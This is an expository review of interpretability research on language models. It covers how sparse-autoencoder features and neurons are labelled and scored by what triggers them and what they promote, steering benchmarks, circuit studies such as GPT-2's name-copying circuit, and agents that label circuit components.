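In the input test, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The feature's activation on a sentence is its highest value on any token. The label passes if the average activation is higher for the five sentences that should activate the feature than for the other five.

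For the output test, the model under study continues three open-ended openings, such as "I think", with the feature clamped at four values, which yields 12 short texts. The researchers choose values that shift the model's next-token probabilities by set amounts, large enough to affect the text but small enough to keep it readable. They repeat the procedure with two other features chosen at random. A judge model then reads the original feature's label and picks which of the three sets of texts matches it, so a random guess would be right one time in three.

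The table gives the percentage of labels that passed the input test (before the slash) and the output test (after it). The last column is for labels that an explainer wrote from all three kinds of evidence. The 95% margins of error are 1 to 3 points.

| Features | Activating texts | VocabProj | TokenChange | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, SAE on residual stream | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.1 / 56.5 | 44.7 / 54.9 | 66.6 / 64.9 |
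| Gemma-2 2B, SAE on MLP | 50.4 / 35.1 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 55.7 / 48.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, SAE on residual stream | 30.3 / 71.8 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 36.0 / 71.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, MLP neurons | 85.6 / 36.9 | 71.2 / 45.8 | 74.0 / 43.8 | 86.2 / 41.8 |

Labels from activating texts did best of the three single methods on the input test in every row, and in three further sets of features from Llama-3.1 and GPT-2. On the output test, some of these labels were nearly useless. With the labels for Gemma-2's MLP features, the judge picked the right texts 35.1% of the time, which is within the margin of error of guessing.

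On the output test, the output-based method TokenChange beat activating texts in six of the seven sets, once by only 0.2 points. VocabProj, also output-based, beat them in four and lost clearly on the residual-stream features of Llama-3.1. These results are more mixed than Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest when they write that the output-based methods won across all models and feature types. Output-based labels do better for Gemma-2's residual stream and for Llama's neurons, but their advantage depends on the model and on where the feature is in it.

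The input scores in different rows are not comparable. An SAE feature is usually zero, and if it is zero on all ten sentences, the two averages are equal and the label fails. A neuron's activation is almost never zero, so even a worthless label should pass about half the time. This probably explains much of the gap between the 85.6% for neurons and the 30.3% for the SAE features of Llama-3.1.

Combining the evidence helped most on Gemma-2's residual stream, where the pass rate was 10 points higher on the input test and 8 points higher on the output test than with the best single method. But for Llama's neurons, the combined label did worse on the output test than VocabProj alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tried joining the three methods' labels end to end. In all four cases, the joined labels did better on the output test than a single label based on all the evidence, possibly because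 they gave the judge more to match, but they did worse on the input test.

More work on describing what activates a feature brought little improvement in predicting its effects. For Llama's neurons, the research group Transluce wrote several candidate labels from activating texts and kept the one with the best simulation score. This raised the input pass rate from 85.6% to 89.8%, but the output pass rate only from 36.9% to 39.0%.

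A judge model could be biased, so six graduate students also rated labels for 100 features. Their ratings put the methods in the same order as the automatic test, with the combined labels best on both inputs and outputs, although VocabProj did slightly worse on outputs than in the automatic test.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then compared two labels for each of 100 Gemma-2 features, one from activating texts and one from VocabProj, using only labels that had passed the tests. The two labels were similar in 41% of cases, and in 23% the output label was a more general version of the trigger label. In another 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, like business competition and war. One such feature activates on political events and milestones and promotes words for days, weeks and months. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. So for about a third of these features,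 a reader who knew only the triggers would have guessed the wrong subject for the output. The share may be higher among features whose labels failed a test.

A newer approach gives the explainer tools as well as evidence. The LessWrong post *automating interpretability with agents* describes an agent that uses Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to label Gemma-2 features. The agent can look up the tokens a feature promotes, steer with the feature, test borderline inputs, and revise its label after seeing the score.

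### Features that never seem to activate

The usual method gives no label to a feature with no known triggers. Researchers call such features dead, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that they make up as much as 29% of the features in some Gemma-2 SAEs. But a feature may look dead only because the text sample lacked inputs that activate it, and VocabProj and TokenChange can suggest such inputs.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 dead features from Gemma-2 2B. For each one, a language model wrote 150 sentences based on the output labels, and the researchers built another 1,450 strings from the promoted and suppressed tokens. Of the residual-stream features, 62% activated on at least one of these prompts, as did 9.1% of the MLP features. One revived feature, in layer 23, promotes words about games and players and activated on a heading about "player agency" and branching narratives.

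Most of the revivals were less natural than this. In 73% of them, the successful prompt was a single token placed right after the start-of-text marker, and in only 12% it was one of the written sentences. Many of these features may respond to a certain word only when it comes first, which is rare in ordinary text. The result shows that features called "dead" are often just inactive on the sample used. It is weaker evidence that the revived features matter when the model reads or writes normal prose.

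### Input scores and output scores

To find which features are worth steering with, Arad and colleagues scored the features themselves instead of their labels. Both scores use ℓ, the top 20 tokens on the feature's logit-lens list.

For the input score, they take between 20 and 100 sentences that activate the feature strongly and collect the most strongly activating token from each. Call this collection T. Then

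S_in = (number of tokens in T that are also in ℓ) / (number of tokens in T)

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and steer hard with the feature, at 10 times the largest feature activation. They find the token from ℓ that now ranks highest among the model's predictions, and note its rank r and probability p. With |V| for the size of the vocabulary,

P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

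S_out = P with steering − P without steering

Because the vocabulary is so large, the factor in brackets is almost exactly 1 for any token near the top. The output score is therefore roughly the probability, after steering, of the highest-ranked token on the feature's list.

The "primary" feature, from layer 8 of Gemma-2, has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. About four-fifths of the tokens that activate it most are forms of "primary", which are also the tokens on its list, but steering with it hardly raises their probability. The "hair" feature, from layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. After steering, the model gives a hair word a probability of around 81% as the continuation of "In my experience,". A hair word would normally be unlikely there, so this is a sign that the intervention is strong.

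The names of the scores are a little misleading. A feature with a low input score can still respond to the input; the score is low because the feature's triggers and its promoted tokens are different words. The business-and-war feature would presumably score near zero, although its triggers are clear. Similarly, steering can have an intelligible effect even when the output score is low. Strong steering with the "primary" feature produces repetitions of "school", which the score doesn't count because "school" isn't among the listed tokens.

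Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random features in every layer of two Gemma-2 models, 6,800 features in total. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between tended to score low on both, which may mean that they do intermediate work that neither score measures. The logit lens is also known to be less reliable in early layers. Arad and colleagues reply that many early features have coherent token lists that match their triggers. That is a good reason to think the lists mean something, but a feature in layer 3 could still affect the output through later layers in ways its list doesn't show.

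Only a few features scored high on both measures, and steering with these often went slightly wrong. A feature in layer 18 has "contact" at the top of its list, an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22. When steered with it, the model repeatedly wrote "lenses". Another feature, with "mission" words at the top of its list, produced "statement". In each case the model behaved as though it had just read the top word and were predicting the next one. Using word statistics, Arad and colleagues confirmed that features with high input scores tended to produce words that commonly occur next to their top token, even when their output scores were high. They conclude that such features may be less suitable for steering.

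### How much does filtering by output score help?

Arad and colleagues first tested the output score by discarding low-scoring features and steering with the rest. They measured success by counting how many tokens from ℓ appeared in each 20-token continuation. Without filtering, the average was 0.5 to 0.6 tokens. Keeping only features that scored at least 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Restricting the test to later layers, without filtering by score, raised the average to about 0.8, so part of the gain comes from depth.

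This experiment is partly circular. The output score measures whether steering promotes the tokens in ℓ after one prompt, and the success measure counts the same tokens after fifty prompts, including that one, so their agreement is unsurprising. The experiment usefully shows that a quick test on a single next token predicts what happens over a longer text, but it can't show that the text is about the intended concept.

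Arad and colleagues' evaluation on AxBench is more independent. AxBench is a steering benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, and its main result was that SAEs did worse than much simpler methods. The part Arad and colleagues used has 1,000 pairs of a concept and an SAE feature, from layers 20 and 31 of the chat version of Gemma-2 9B. A judge model gives each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, being fluent, and relating to the instruction. The score for a concept is the harmonic mean of the three average ratings, so an average of zero on any of the three makes the score zero.

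| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| *Scores reported by Wu and colleagues* | | |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained on labelled examples) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| *Scores from Arad and colleagues' own run* | | |
| SAE features, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
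| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe overstates the effect of filtering, because it compares their filtered scores with the scores published by Wu and colleagues. Their own unfiltered run already scored well above the published results, a gap they attribute to a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge. Compared with that run, filtering multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, about three-quarters of the total rise was therefore already present without filtering.

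Filtering also changes which concepts the average covers. Each concept in the benchmark comes with one feature, so removing the feature removes the concept. Arad and colleagues do not state how many concepts were left at each threshold, but in their random sample from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features. The scores for the rival methods, taken from Wu and colleagues, still cover the full set. If the remaining concepts are easier to steer towards, perhaps because a handful of words can express them, the rival methods would also do better on them. A fair comparison would score every method on the same remaining concepts, or find a better feature for each removed concept. At layer 20, the score dips from 0.373 to 0.338 as the threshold rises, which also suggests that the averages are noisy or that the mix of concepts is changing.

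The logit lens also affects this test, though less directly. The judge isn't given the token list, but Arad and colleagues chose each feature's steering strength using a formula that rewards tokens from ℓ and penalises incoherent text. If a feature never promotes its listed tokens, steering it more strongly doesn't improve its score under this formula. In the paper's examples from the earlier experiment, such features got the lowest available strength. Some of the unfiltered features may therefore have scored badly on AxBench because they were steered too weakly.

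Arad and colleagues report that, at layer 20, the filtered SAE features score 90.7% as high as the best method that works on the model's internal representations. According to their own table, that method is ReFT-r1 and the correct figure is 87%; 90.7% is the ratio to LoRA's score. At layer 31, the filtered features beat ReFT-r1 by 0.470 to 0.401, but the unfiltered features nearly beat it too.

Within a single run and with a judge that rates the concept itself, features with high output scores still steer better on average than features in general. The output score is therefore good for choosing among many candidate features, but it doesn't help when a concept's only known feature scores too low. Asking for the concept in the prompt, however, scored about twice as high as the best SAE result.

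### More precise labels and several labels

Other work has tried to improve the labels, mostly those that describe what activates a feature. Boggust and colleagues replaced English sentences with a small formal language, which they call semantic regexes. It has terms for an exact string, any form of a word, and any member of a category, which can be combined in sequence or restricted to a context. The label for a feature that activates on times followed by "p.m." is `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`. The English label for the same feature referred to time "in the 'p.m.' format", which one reader took to mean any time in the evening.

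These formal labels predicted activations about as well as English ones and were shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 55 and 139 for two kinds of English label. They were also more consistent. When the explainer saw a different sample of activating texts for the same feature, it produced an identical label 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the two kinds of English label. In a study with 24 AI experts, participants who read a formal label were at least as good at writing activating and non-activating phrases for 9 of 12 features as those who read an English one. In other cases, the formal label was too terse. For example, people who read the formal label for days of the week wrote just "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly, whereas those who read the longer English label wrote full sentences, which worked better.

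Boggust and colleagues designed the language by surveying thousands of activation patterns, and it has no term for what a feature promotes. They suggest that later versions could distinguish input features from output features. For now, in a rule like "if the text concerns business rivalry, promote 'war'", a semantic regex states the condition more exactly but leaves out the consequence.

A single label can also fail when a feature has several unrelated triggers. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) therefore writes five labels per feature. The method collects 1,000 passages from the top 1% of activations, groups them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model label each cluster. OpenAI had marked one neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions,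 and indefinite articles before nouns.

The paper's main measure is an AUC for how well a feature's activations separate text that fits the label from ordinary text. On GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five labels scored 0.85 on average, against 0.64 for the labels of Bills and colleagues. This comparison favors PRISM because it sets the best of five labels against a single one. When the researchers gave each neuron five labels that belonged to other neurons, the best of the five still scored 0.65. The average PRISM label also scored 0.65, about the same as the older labels. These results suggest that PRISM finds at least one good label for most neurons, well above what chance would give, but that its typical label is no better than the older ones.

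For Gemma-2's SAE features, the order changed. The combined labels of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, which include output evidence, scored 0.58 against 0.54 for the best of PRISM's five labels, though the margins of error overlap widely. Output evidence also helped in the input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, which is a little odd because both tests concern what activates a feature. Promoted tokens may help an explainer decide which of several patterns in the activating texts is relevant.

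### A separate score for effects

Puri and colleagues score each label on four measures, and only one of them concerns effects. Clarity is high if text written from the label activates the feature more than random text does. Responsiveness is high if, in natural text, passages that fit the label activate the feature more than passages that don't. Purity is high if the strongest activations come only from passages that fit. For the fourth measure, faithfulness, they multiply the feature's activation by a range of factors, let the model continue random passages, and have a judge decide which continuations contain the concept:

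faithfulness = max(R_best − R_0, 0) / (1 − R_0)

R_0 is the share of continuations that contain the concept when the feature is at zero, and R_best is the highest share at any of the factors. If the concept appears in 2% of continuations with the feature at zero and in 30% at the best factor, faithfulness is 0.28/0.98, or about 0.29. A score of 1 would mean that at some factor every continuation contains the concept.

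They compared four sources of labels for 1,000 SAE features in layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B. Neuronpedia is a public website that hosts features and their automatic labels.

| Source of the label | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Distinctive words in activating texts | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Promoted tokens (unembedding) | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
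| Activating texts, improved prompt | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

Labels from promoted tokens had the highest faithfulness and the lowest clarity, which agrees with the results of Gur-Arieh and colleagues from a different test. The three sources based on activating texts differ widely in clarity but have the same faithfulness. Other experiments in the paper follow this pattern. Showing the explainer 50 activating passages instead of 5 raised clarity from 0.56 to 0.60 and left faithfulness at 0.17. Giving it 20 worked examples instead of none raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61, while faithfulness stayed between 0.16 and 0.19. There seems to be a limit to how much closer study of a feature's activating texts can reveal about its effects.

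Even a faithfulness score of 0.29 is low, partly because steering with some features does nothing recognisable, so no label for them can be faithful. For individual neurons in the same model, faithfulness was only about 0.01. The measure also doesn't check whether the steered text is still grammatical, and it gives no credit to a label for a feature that suppresses a concept.

### Choosing many features at once

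People who steer with SAEs often use a hundred or more features together. To choose them, they collect examples with and without the desired behavior and take the features whose activations differ most between the two. Liu, Wang and Zou tested four rules for ranking features this way in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (August 2026). They used three tasks: making text less toxic, changing its sentiment, and handling conflicts between what a prompt states and what the model has learned.

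Success rates rose quickly at first, then levelled off or fell as the number of features grew from 100 to 1,500. This suggests that the ranking did not reliably identify the most effective features, since adding more of those should have helped, or at least done no harm. Liu and colleagues also kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from those ranked between 50 and 150. Some of their 32 sets steered better than the actual top 100, but with that many draws a few would do so by luck, so the levelling-off is the stronger evidence.

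Their remedy is to add features whose vectors are similar to those of the top-ranked ones, since an SAE often splits one concept among several features and only some of them rank highly. This helped in all 24 comparisons on Llama-2 7B and Gemma-2 2B, but in 21 the gain was less than 2.5 percentage points. Liu and colleagues also argue that features close to a probe's direction tend to steer well. Their own results give some reason to doubt this, and other studies have also found that probes steer weakly. On Gemma-2 2B, steering with the probe itself raised the success rate for producing less toxic text only from 62.5% to 63.5%, while a simple difference in means reached 70.8%. On Llama-2 7B, however, the probe did slightly better than the difference in means.

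Labels were little help in checking the selection. Of the five features that one rule ranked highest for reducing toxicity in Gemma-2 2B, two had Neuronpedia labels about anger and vulgar language. The other three had labels about creativity in arts and design, differing values in relationships, and medical test results. Those three may be irrelevant to toxicity. But Neuronpedia's labels are based on the texts that activate a feature, so the three may still affect how toxic the model's output is, with labels that describe only when they activate.

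## How do circuit studies establish what job a component does?

Circuit studies examine one behavior at a time, such as completing a sentence with the right name. To find out what a component contributes to that behavior, researchers trace its output forward to the components that use it. They treat the model as a network whose nodes are attention heads, MLPs or features, with connections from each node to the later nodes it affects. A circuit is the part of this network that produces the behavior.

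The best-known circuit dates from 2022 and comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers and 144 attention heads. Researchers still test new methods on this circuit.

### The name-copying circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The paper calls this task indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object of "gave". It measures performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the correct name higher 99.3% of the time.

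"Interpretability in the Wild" used mean ablation to knock out a head, replacing its output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This removes the head's information about the particular names and which of them is repeated, but keeps what all the sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next. Setting the output to zero would also remove this shared information, which later layers may depend on.

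They also introduced path patching, a more selective form of activation patching. They copied a head's output from a three-name sentence into the run on the original sentence, but only along paths that reach a chosen destination without passing through other heads. When the destination was the final logits, patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 caused a large drop in the logit difference, so these heads directly push the output toward "Mary".

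That result shows that the three heads matter, but not that they copy names. Wang and colleagues therefore measured where the heads attend and found that, on average, 59% of their attention went to "Mary". The more a head attended to a name, the more its output raised that name's score (a correlation above 0.81). They also calculated, for many names, what each head would write if it attended fully to that name. That name was among the five tokens the head promoted most over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. They called the three heads name movers.

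They then worked backwards, using the name movers as the next destination for path patching, and so on. This gave 26 heads in seven groups:

| Heads | Active at | Attend mainly to | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 previous-token heads | "went" | first "John" | record at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
| 3 duplicate-token heads | second "John" | first "John" | signal that the name is a repeat, and where it came before |
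| 4 induction heads | second "John" | "went" | send the same signal by another route |
| 4 S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | final "to" | second "John" | turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| 3 name movers | final "to" | "Mary" | raise the score of the name they attend to |
| 2 negative name movers | final "to" | "Mary" | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| 8 backup name movers | final "to" | varies | copy the name if the name movers are knocked out |

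The duplicate-token heads respond to the second "John", but like the induction heads, they mainly pass on where the name first appeared rather than the name itself. Wang and colleagues showed this by replacing the outputs of both kinds of head with their outputs from other sentences. This did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads when the repeated name had first appeared in a different place, but under 8% as much when the place was the same and the name was different.

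The circuit's 26 heads kept 87% of the model's logit difference when everything outside the circuit was knocked out. A stricter test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checks that the two behave alike. The circuit passed when random sets of heads were removed, but a search for the worst case found sets where the two differed by as much as 3.09, almost all of the original logit difference.

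Ablation alone would also have made the three name movers look unimportant. Although they do most of the copying, knocking out all three lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads made up for the loss.

### Two roles without a topic

Work at Anthropic in 2021 and 2022 described induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a text mentions "Harry Potter" and later has "Harry" again. A previous-token head has recorded at "Potter" that the word before it was "Harry". At the second "Harry", the induction head attends to the position with that record and raises the score of "Potter" as the next word. The head also does this on random sequences of tokens, so its job can't be described by topic.

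Induction heads do a different job in the name circuit. At the second "John", an induction head attends to "went", which it would usually promote as the next word. In this circuit, its output instead serves as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues confirmed that two of these heads behave like standard induction heads on random text, but did not work out how they produce the pointer.

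Entropy neurons are an even clearer case of a role with no topic. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo et al., 2024) describes how they work. Such a neuron adds a large vector to the residual stream in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero. It therefore promotes no words directly, and a list of its promoted tokens would not reveal its role. But the model rescales the stream to a standard size just before unembedding, so the larger the added vector is, the more everything else in the stream shrinks. This moves all the logits closer together, which makes the model less confident without changing the order of the words. For example, if two words have logits of 4 and 2, the first is about 7.4 times as likely as the second. If both logits are halved, it is only about 2.7 times as likely.

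### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing* that components as large as whole attention heads play many unrelated roles across different texts, so they trace features instead. Their features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but learns to imitate the model's MLPs rather than reconstruct its activations. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one.

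The imitation is imperfect. In a small 18-layer model, replacing the MLPs with the largest transcoder left the most likely next token unchanged in only about half of the test cases. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the missing part back in as unlabelled "error" nodes and take the attention weights from the real model's run. With these fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

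effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight of the connection from s to t)

The input to a feature is the sum of all the effects on it. These effects form an attribution graph, which shows which features contributed to the answer and through which other features. Pruning the graph typically removes about nine-tenths of its nodes and reduces the amount of behavior it explains by about a fifth.

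Lindsey and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder of 30 million features. In the graph for the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for "capital" activate "say a capital" features, and features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas and "say a capital" features together promote "say Austin". The graph also shows a shortcut that bypasses the intermediate step.

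To test whether the answer depends on the Texas features, researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The label "Texas" gives only the features' topic, while the graph and the swap show that these features supply the state whose capital the model then names. The label "Say a capital" describes an effect on the output but not what causes it.

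Ameisen and colleagues found it easy to label features that respond to particular words or, like the "say" features, promote particular words. Labelling features in the middle layers was harder and could require examining the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote, and the features they connect to.

Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels but generally found human ones more reliable. Boggust and colleagues cite this relabelling as evidence that automated descriptions fail to capture a feature's role in the network. Two of the Ameisen team's examples show why. In one, the model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, only the word's first letter, D, matters, and all three features promote the same later features, so the researchers group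 them. In the other, the model has to name Michael Jordan's sport. One feature in the "Michael Jordan" group responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. An automated label might well have been "synergy", which would have been accurate but wouldn't have helped explain why the model answered "basketball".

Relabelling by hand leaves room for wishful thinking, so Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions. They report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. The graphs also don't explain why attention heads attend where they do, so they would not show the main job of the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2, which is to redirect the attention of other heads.

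### One head on ordinary text

All these labels come from a few sentences of one type. One of the negative name movers, head 7 in layer 10, is among the few components researchers have tested on general text. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) ran GPT-2 small on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to the model's training data.

McDougall and colleagues found that the attention head they studied counteracts naive repetition, which they call copy suppression. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's score, which leaves more probability for "war". The researchers then sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head had the largest effect, which account for half of its benefit to the model. In 80% of the sampled cases, the head's behavior met their criteria for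 copy suppression.

They also checked the head's weights. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token would make that token one of the ten the head suppresses most. In a simplified calculation, predicting a token made the head attend most to that token for 95.7% of the vocabulary.

To measure how much of the head's work this explains, they deleted everything it does except copy suppression. They kept its attention only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most inclined to predict next, and kept its output only where it lowered the score of the token attended to. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal (D) and compared this with knocking out the head's direct effect completely:

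share explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(head knocked out)

The result was 76.9%, which covers only the head's direct effect on the output, though most of the head's benefit comes from that effect. McDougall and colleagues also could not predict exactly when the head would suppress a token, or how strongly.

"Negative name mover" was accurate for the sentences Wang and colleagues used, but the restriction to names came from those sentences. "Suppresses copying" covers both names and ordinary text. It also helps explain why knocking out the name movers did so little damage. Once nothing is copying "Mary", the negative heads have nothing to suppress and stop lowering its score. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the model's recovery from the knockout to the two negative heads.

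### Altered prompts

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the whole name circuit on sentences where it should fail. Wang and colleagues had summarized the circuit's algorithm in three steps: list the names, drop any that are repeated, and output the one that remains. One variant adds "Mary was happy" just before "John gave a drink to", so both names are repeated and none would remain. A second variant mentions Mary three times.

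The table gives the logit differences. The last column is for new circuits that Nainani and colleagues built for the altered prompts.

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once | 3.484 | 3.119 | – |
| Mary twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| Mary three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

The model still prefers "Mary", though by a smaller margin each time. The original circuit does better than the model it is supposed to explain, and Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. The original circuit includes connections to the duplicate-token heads from the second "John" but not from the second "Mary", because the original sentences had no second "Mary". Researchers test the circuit by knocking out everything outside it, which removes the only signal that "Mary" is also repeated. The circuit then suppresses "John" every time.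 In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names.

The new circuits contain the same 26 heads as the original. They keep its 110 connections and add 10 when Mary appears twice and 20 when she appears three times, so 92% and 85% of their connections come from the original. Nainani and colleagues built the new circuits by adding to the old one, which favors a high overlap. But a fresh search with path patching found the same name movers and inhibition heads.

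The labels for individual heads therefore held up better than the algorithm pieced together from them, though a few needed changing. "S-inhibition" is too narrow because these heads can suppress either name, so Nainani and colleagues call them inhibition heads. The old label for one of the previous-token heads didn't reflect that it attends mostly to whichever name came first. This behavior may help determine which name the model suppresses.

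### Copying tokens and copying meanings

A label like "copies earlier text" can also cover different jobs. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy the next token from heads that copy a whole word or name. For example, the word "waxwing" is three tokens, "w", "ax" and "wing". Just before the word repeats, a head that copies tokens should raise the score of "w", while a head that copies the whole word should also make "ax" more likely as the token after "w".

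Feucht and colleagues patched every head in four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured each head's effect on copying tokens, using random tokens, and on copying concepts, using 1,024 names of people and things. The two rankings had little overlap, though some heads did both. Token-copying heads tended to attend to the token about to come next, while concept-copying heads tended to attend to the end of the word.

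Feucht and colleagues then knocked out the highest-ranked heads of each kind. Without the concept-copying heads, Llama-2 7B got worse at translating words and giving synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy nonsense. Without the token-copying heads, it could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. When they removed 32 token-copying heads and asked for an exact copy of a sentence, the model paraphrased it. In the same test, Llama-3 8B rewrote a Python loop as a one-line list comprehension. The pattern was less clear in the fourth model, Pythia.

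In another experiment, they took the concept-copying heads' outputs from a prompt that translates the Spanish for "child" into Italian, and patched them into a prompt that translates a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese for "child". When they instead patched a third set of heads, which carry information about the task, the word kept its meaning but came out in the other prompt's target language. The role of the concept-copying heads is to deliver a word's meaning, and the subject matter of what they deliver changes with the text.

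### When the position or the task changes

A feature's effect can depend on where it is active. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the second line began, and helped steer that line towards the word. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" changed the last word only when done at the line break. "Rabbit" describes the features' subject matter, but they have the role of planned last word only at that position.

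Circuit studies usually interpret components on a single task. *S^3martCirc* (2026) compares circuits from two tasks and finds familiar roles, such as previous-token and mover heads, in both. But two heads with the same general role can respond to different things.

*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) reports an experiment that kept the facts in a prompt the same and changed only the task. Each prompt states whether three arrows are present: from A to B, from B to C, and from A to C. One instruction asks about the first arrow and another about the second. Mohapatra and Bassett left the written instruction at "first" but added the average difference between activations under the two instructions to an early layer. Gemma-2 9B and Qwen3 14B then answered about the second arrow, and the same later heads responded to different facts. A head labeled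 "reads the first fact" would therefore need the broader label "reads the fact the task requires", which would hold for both tasks, much as "copies an earlier name" holds for both Mary and John.

The effect of one head on another also changed. In a small Falcon model, one head's influence on a later head more than doubled, from 0.0107 to 0.0238 (in standardised units), when the task switched from checking for a two-step path to checking for a direct arrow. Mohapatra and Bassett then tried to predict how a change in one head would alter a later one. Using the relationship measured for the current task, rather than an average over both tasks, cut the error by 53.6% in Gemma but by only 5.0% in Qwen. The accuracy lost by using a fixed description of a connection therefore seems to depend heavily on the model.

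### Can language models label and check roles?

Labelling circuits is slow. The LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* cites an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to analyse one attribution graph. In 2025, Feldhus and Kopf still considered describing arbitrary circuits automatically an open problem. Two studies from 2026 used language-model agents for this work.

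In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 label the components of six published circuits. For each component, the agent proposed several hypotheses, ran experiments such as activation patching, and revised them, making about 14 tool calls on average. Its labels often matched the published ones, but overall it did no better than the same model given a fixed set of results and no way to run more experiments.

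Agreement with published labels turned out to be a poor test. Claude could list the heads of the name circuit and their jobs from memory, without running any experiments. The published labels could also be wrong. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support the label "previous-token head" for one head in the small model Pythia-160M. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of general text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them.

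Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published labels. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They swapped pairs of heads and used the resulting changes as distances, then calculated how much closer each head was to its own group than to other groups, on a scale from −1 to 1. In five circuits, groups defined by human experts scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The expert groups are clearly better than chance, but heads with the same label are only loosely interchangeable. This may be partly because heads in different layers read and write information in different forms, even when they do similar jobs.

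In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had an agent label the roles of components in 84 small models. To avoid memorised answers, they used models trained to follow known programs. One program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". An early component marks each "x", and a later one aggregates the marks. Because the programs determine the right answer for all 163 components, Khan and colleagues could grade the agent's labels directly.

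The best agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the correct role from five broad options for 79% of components. Always choosing the most common role would have scored 44%. Describing the specific job was harder, and the best score was 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually formed reasonable hypotheses but often failed to test them properly, because their plans were incomplete or their code didn't run. Only 52% of GPT-5.4's code runs finished without an error.

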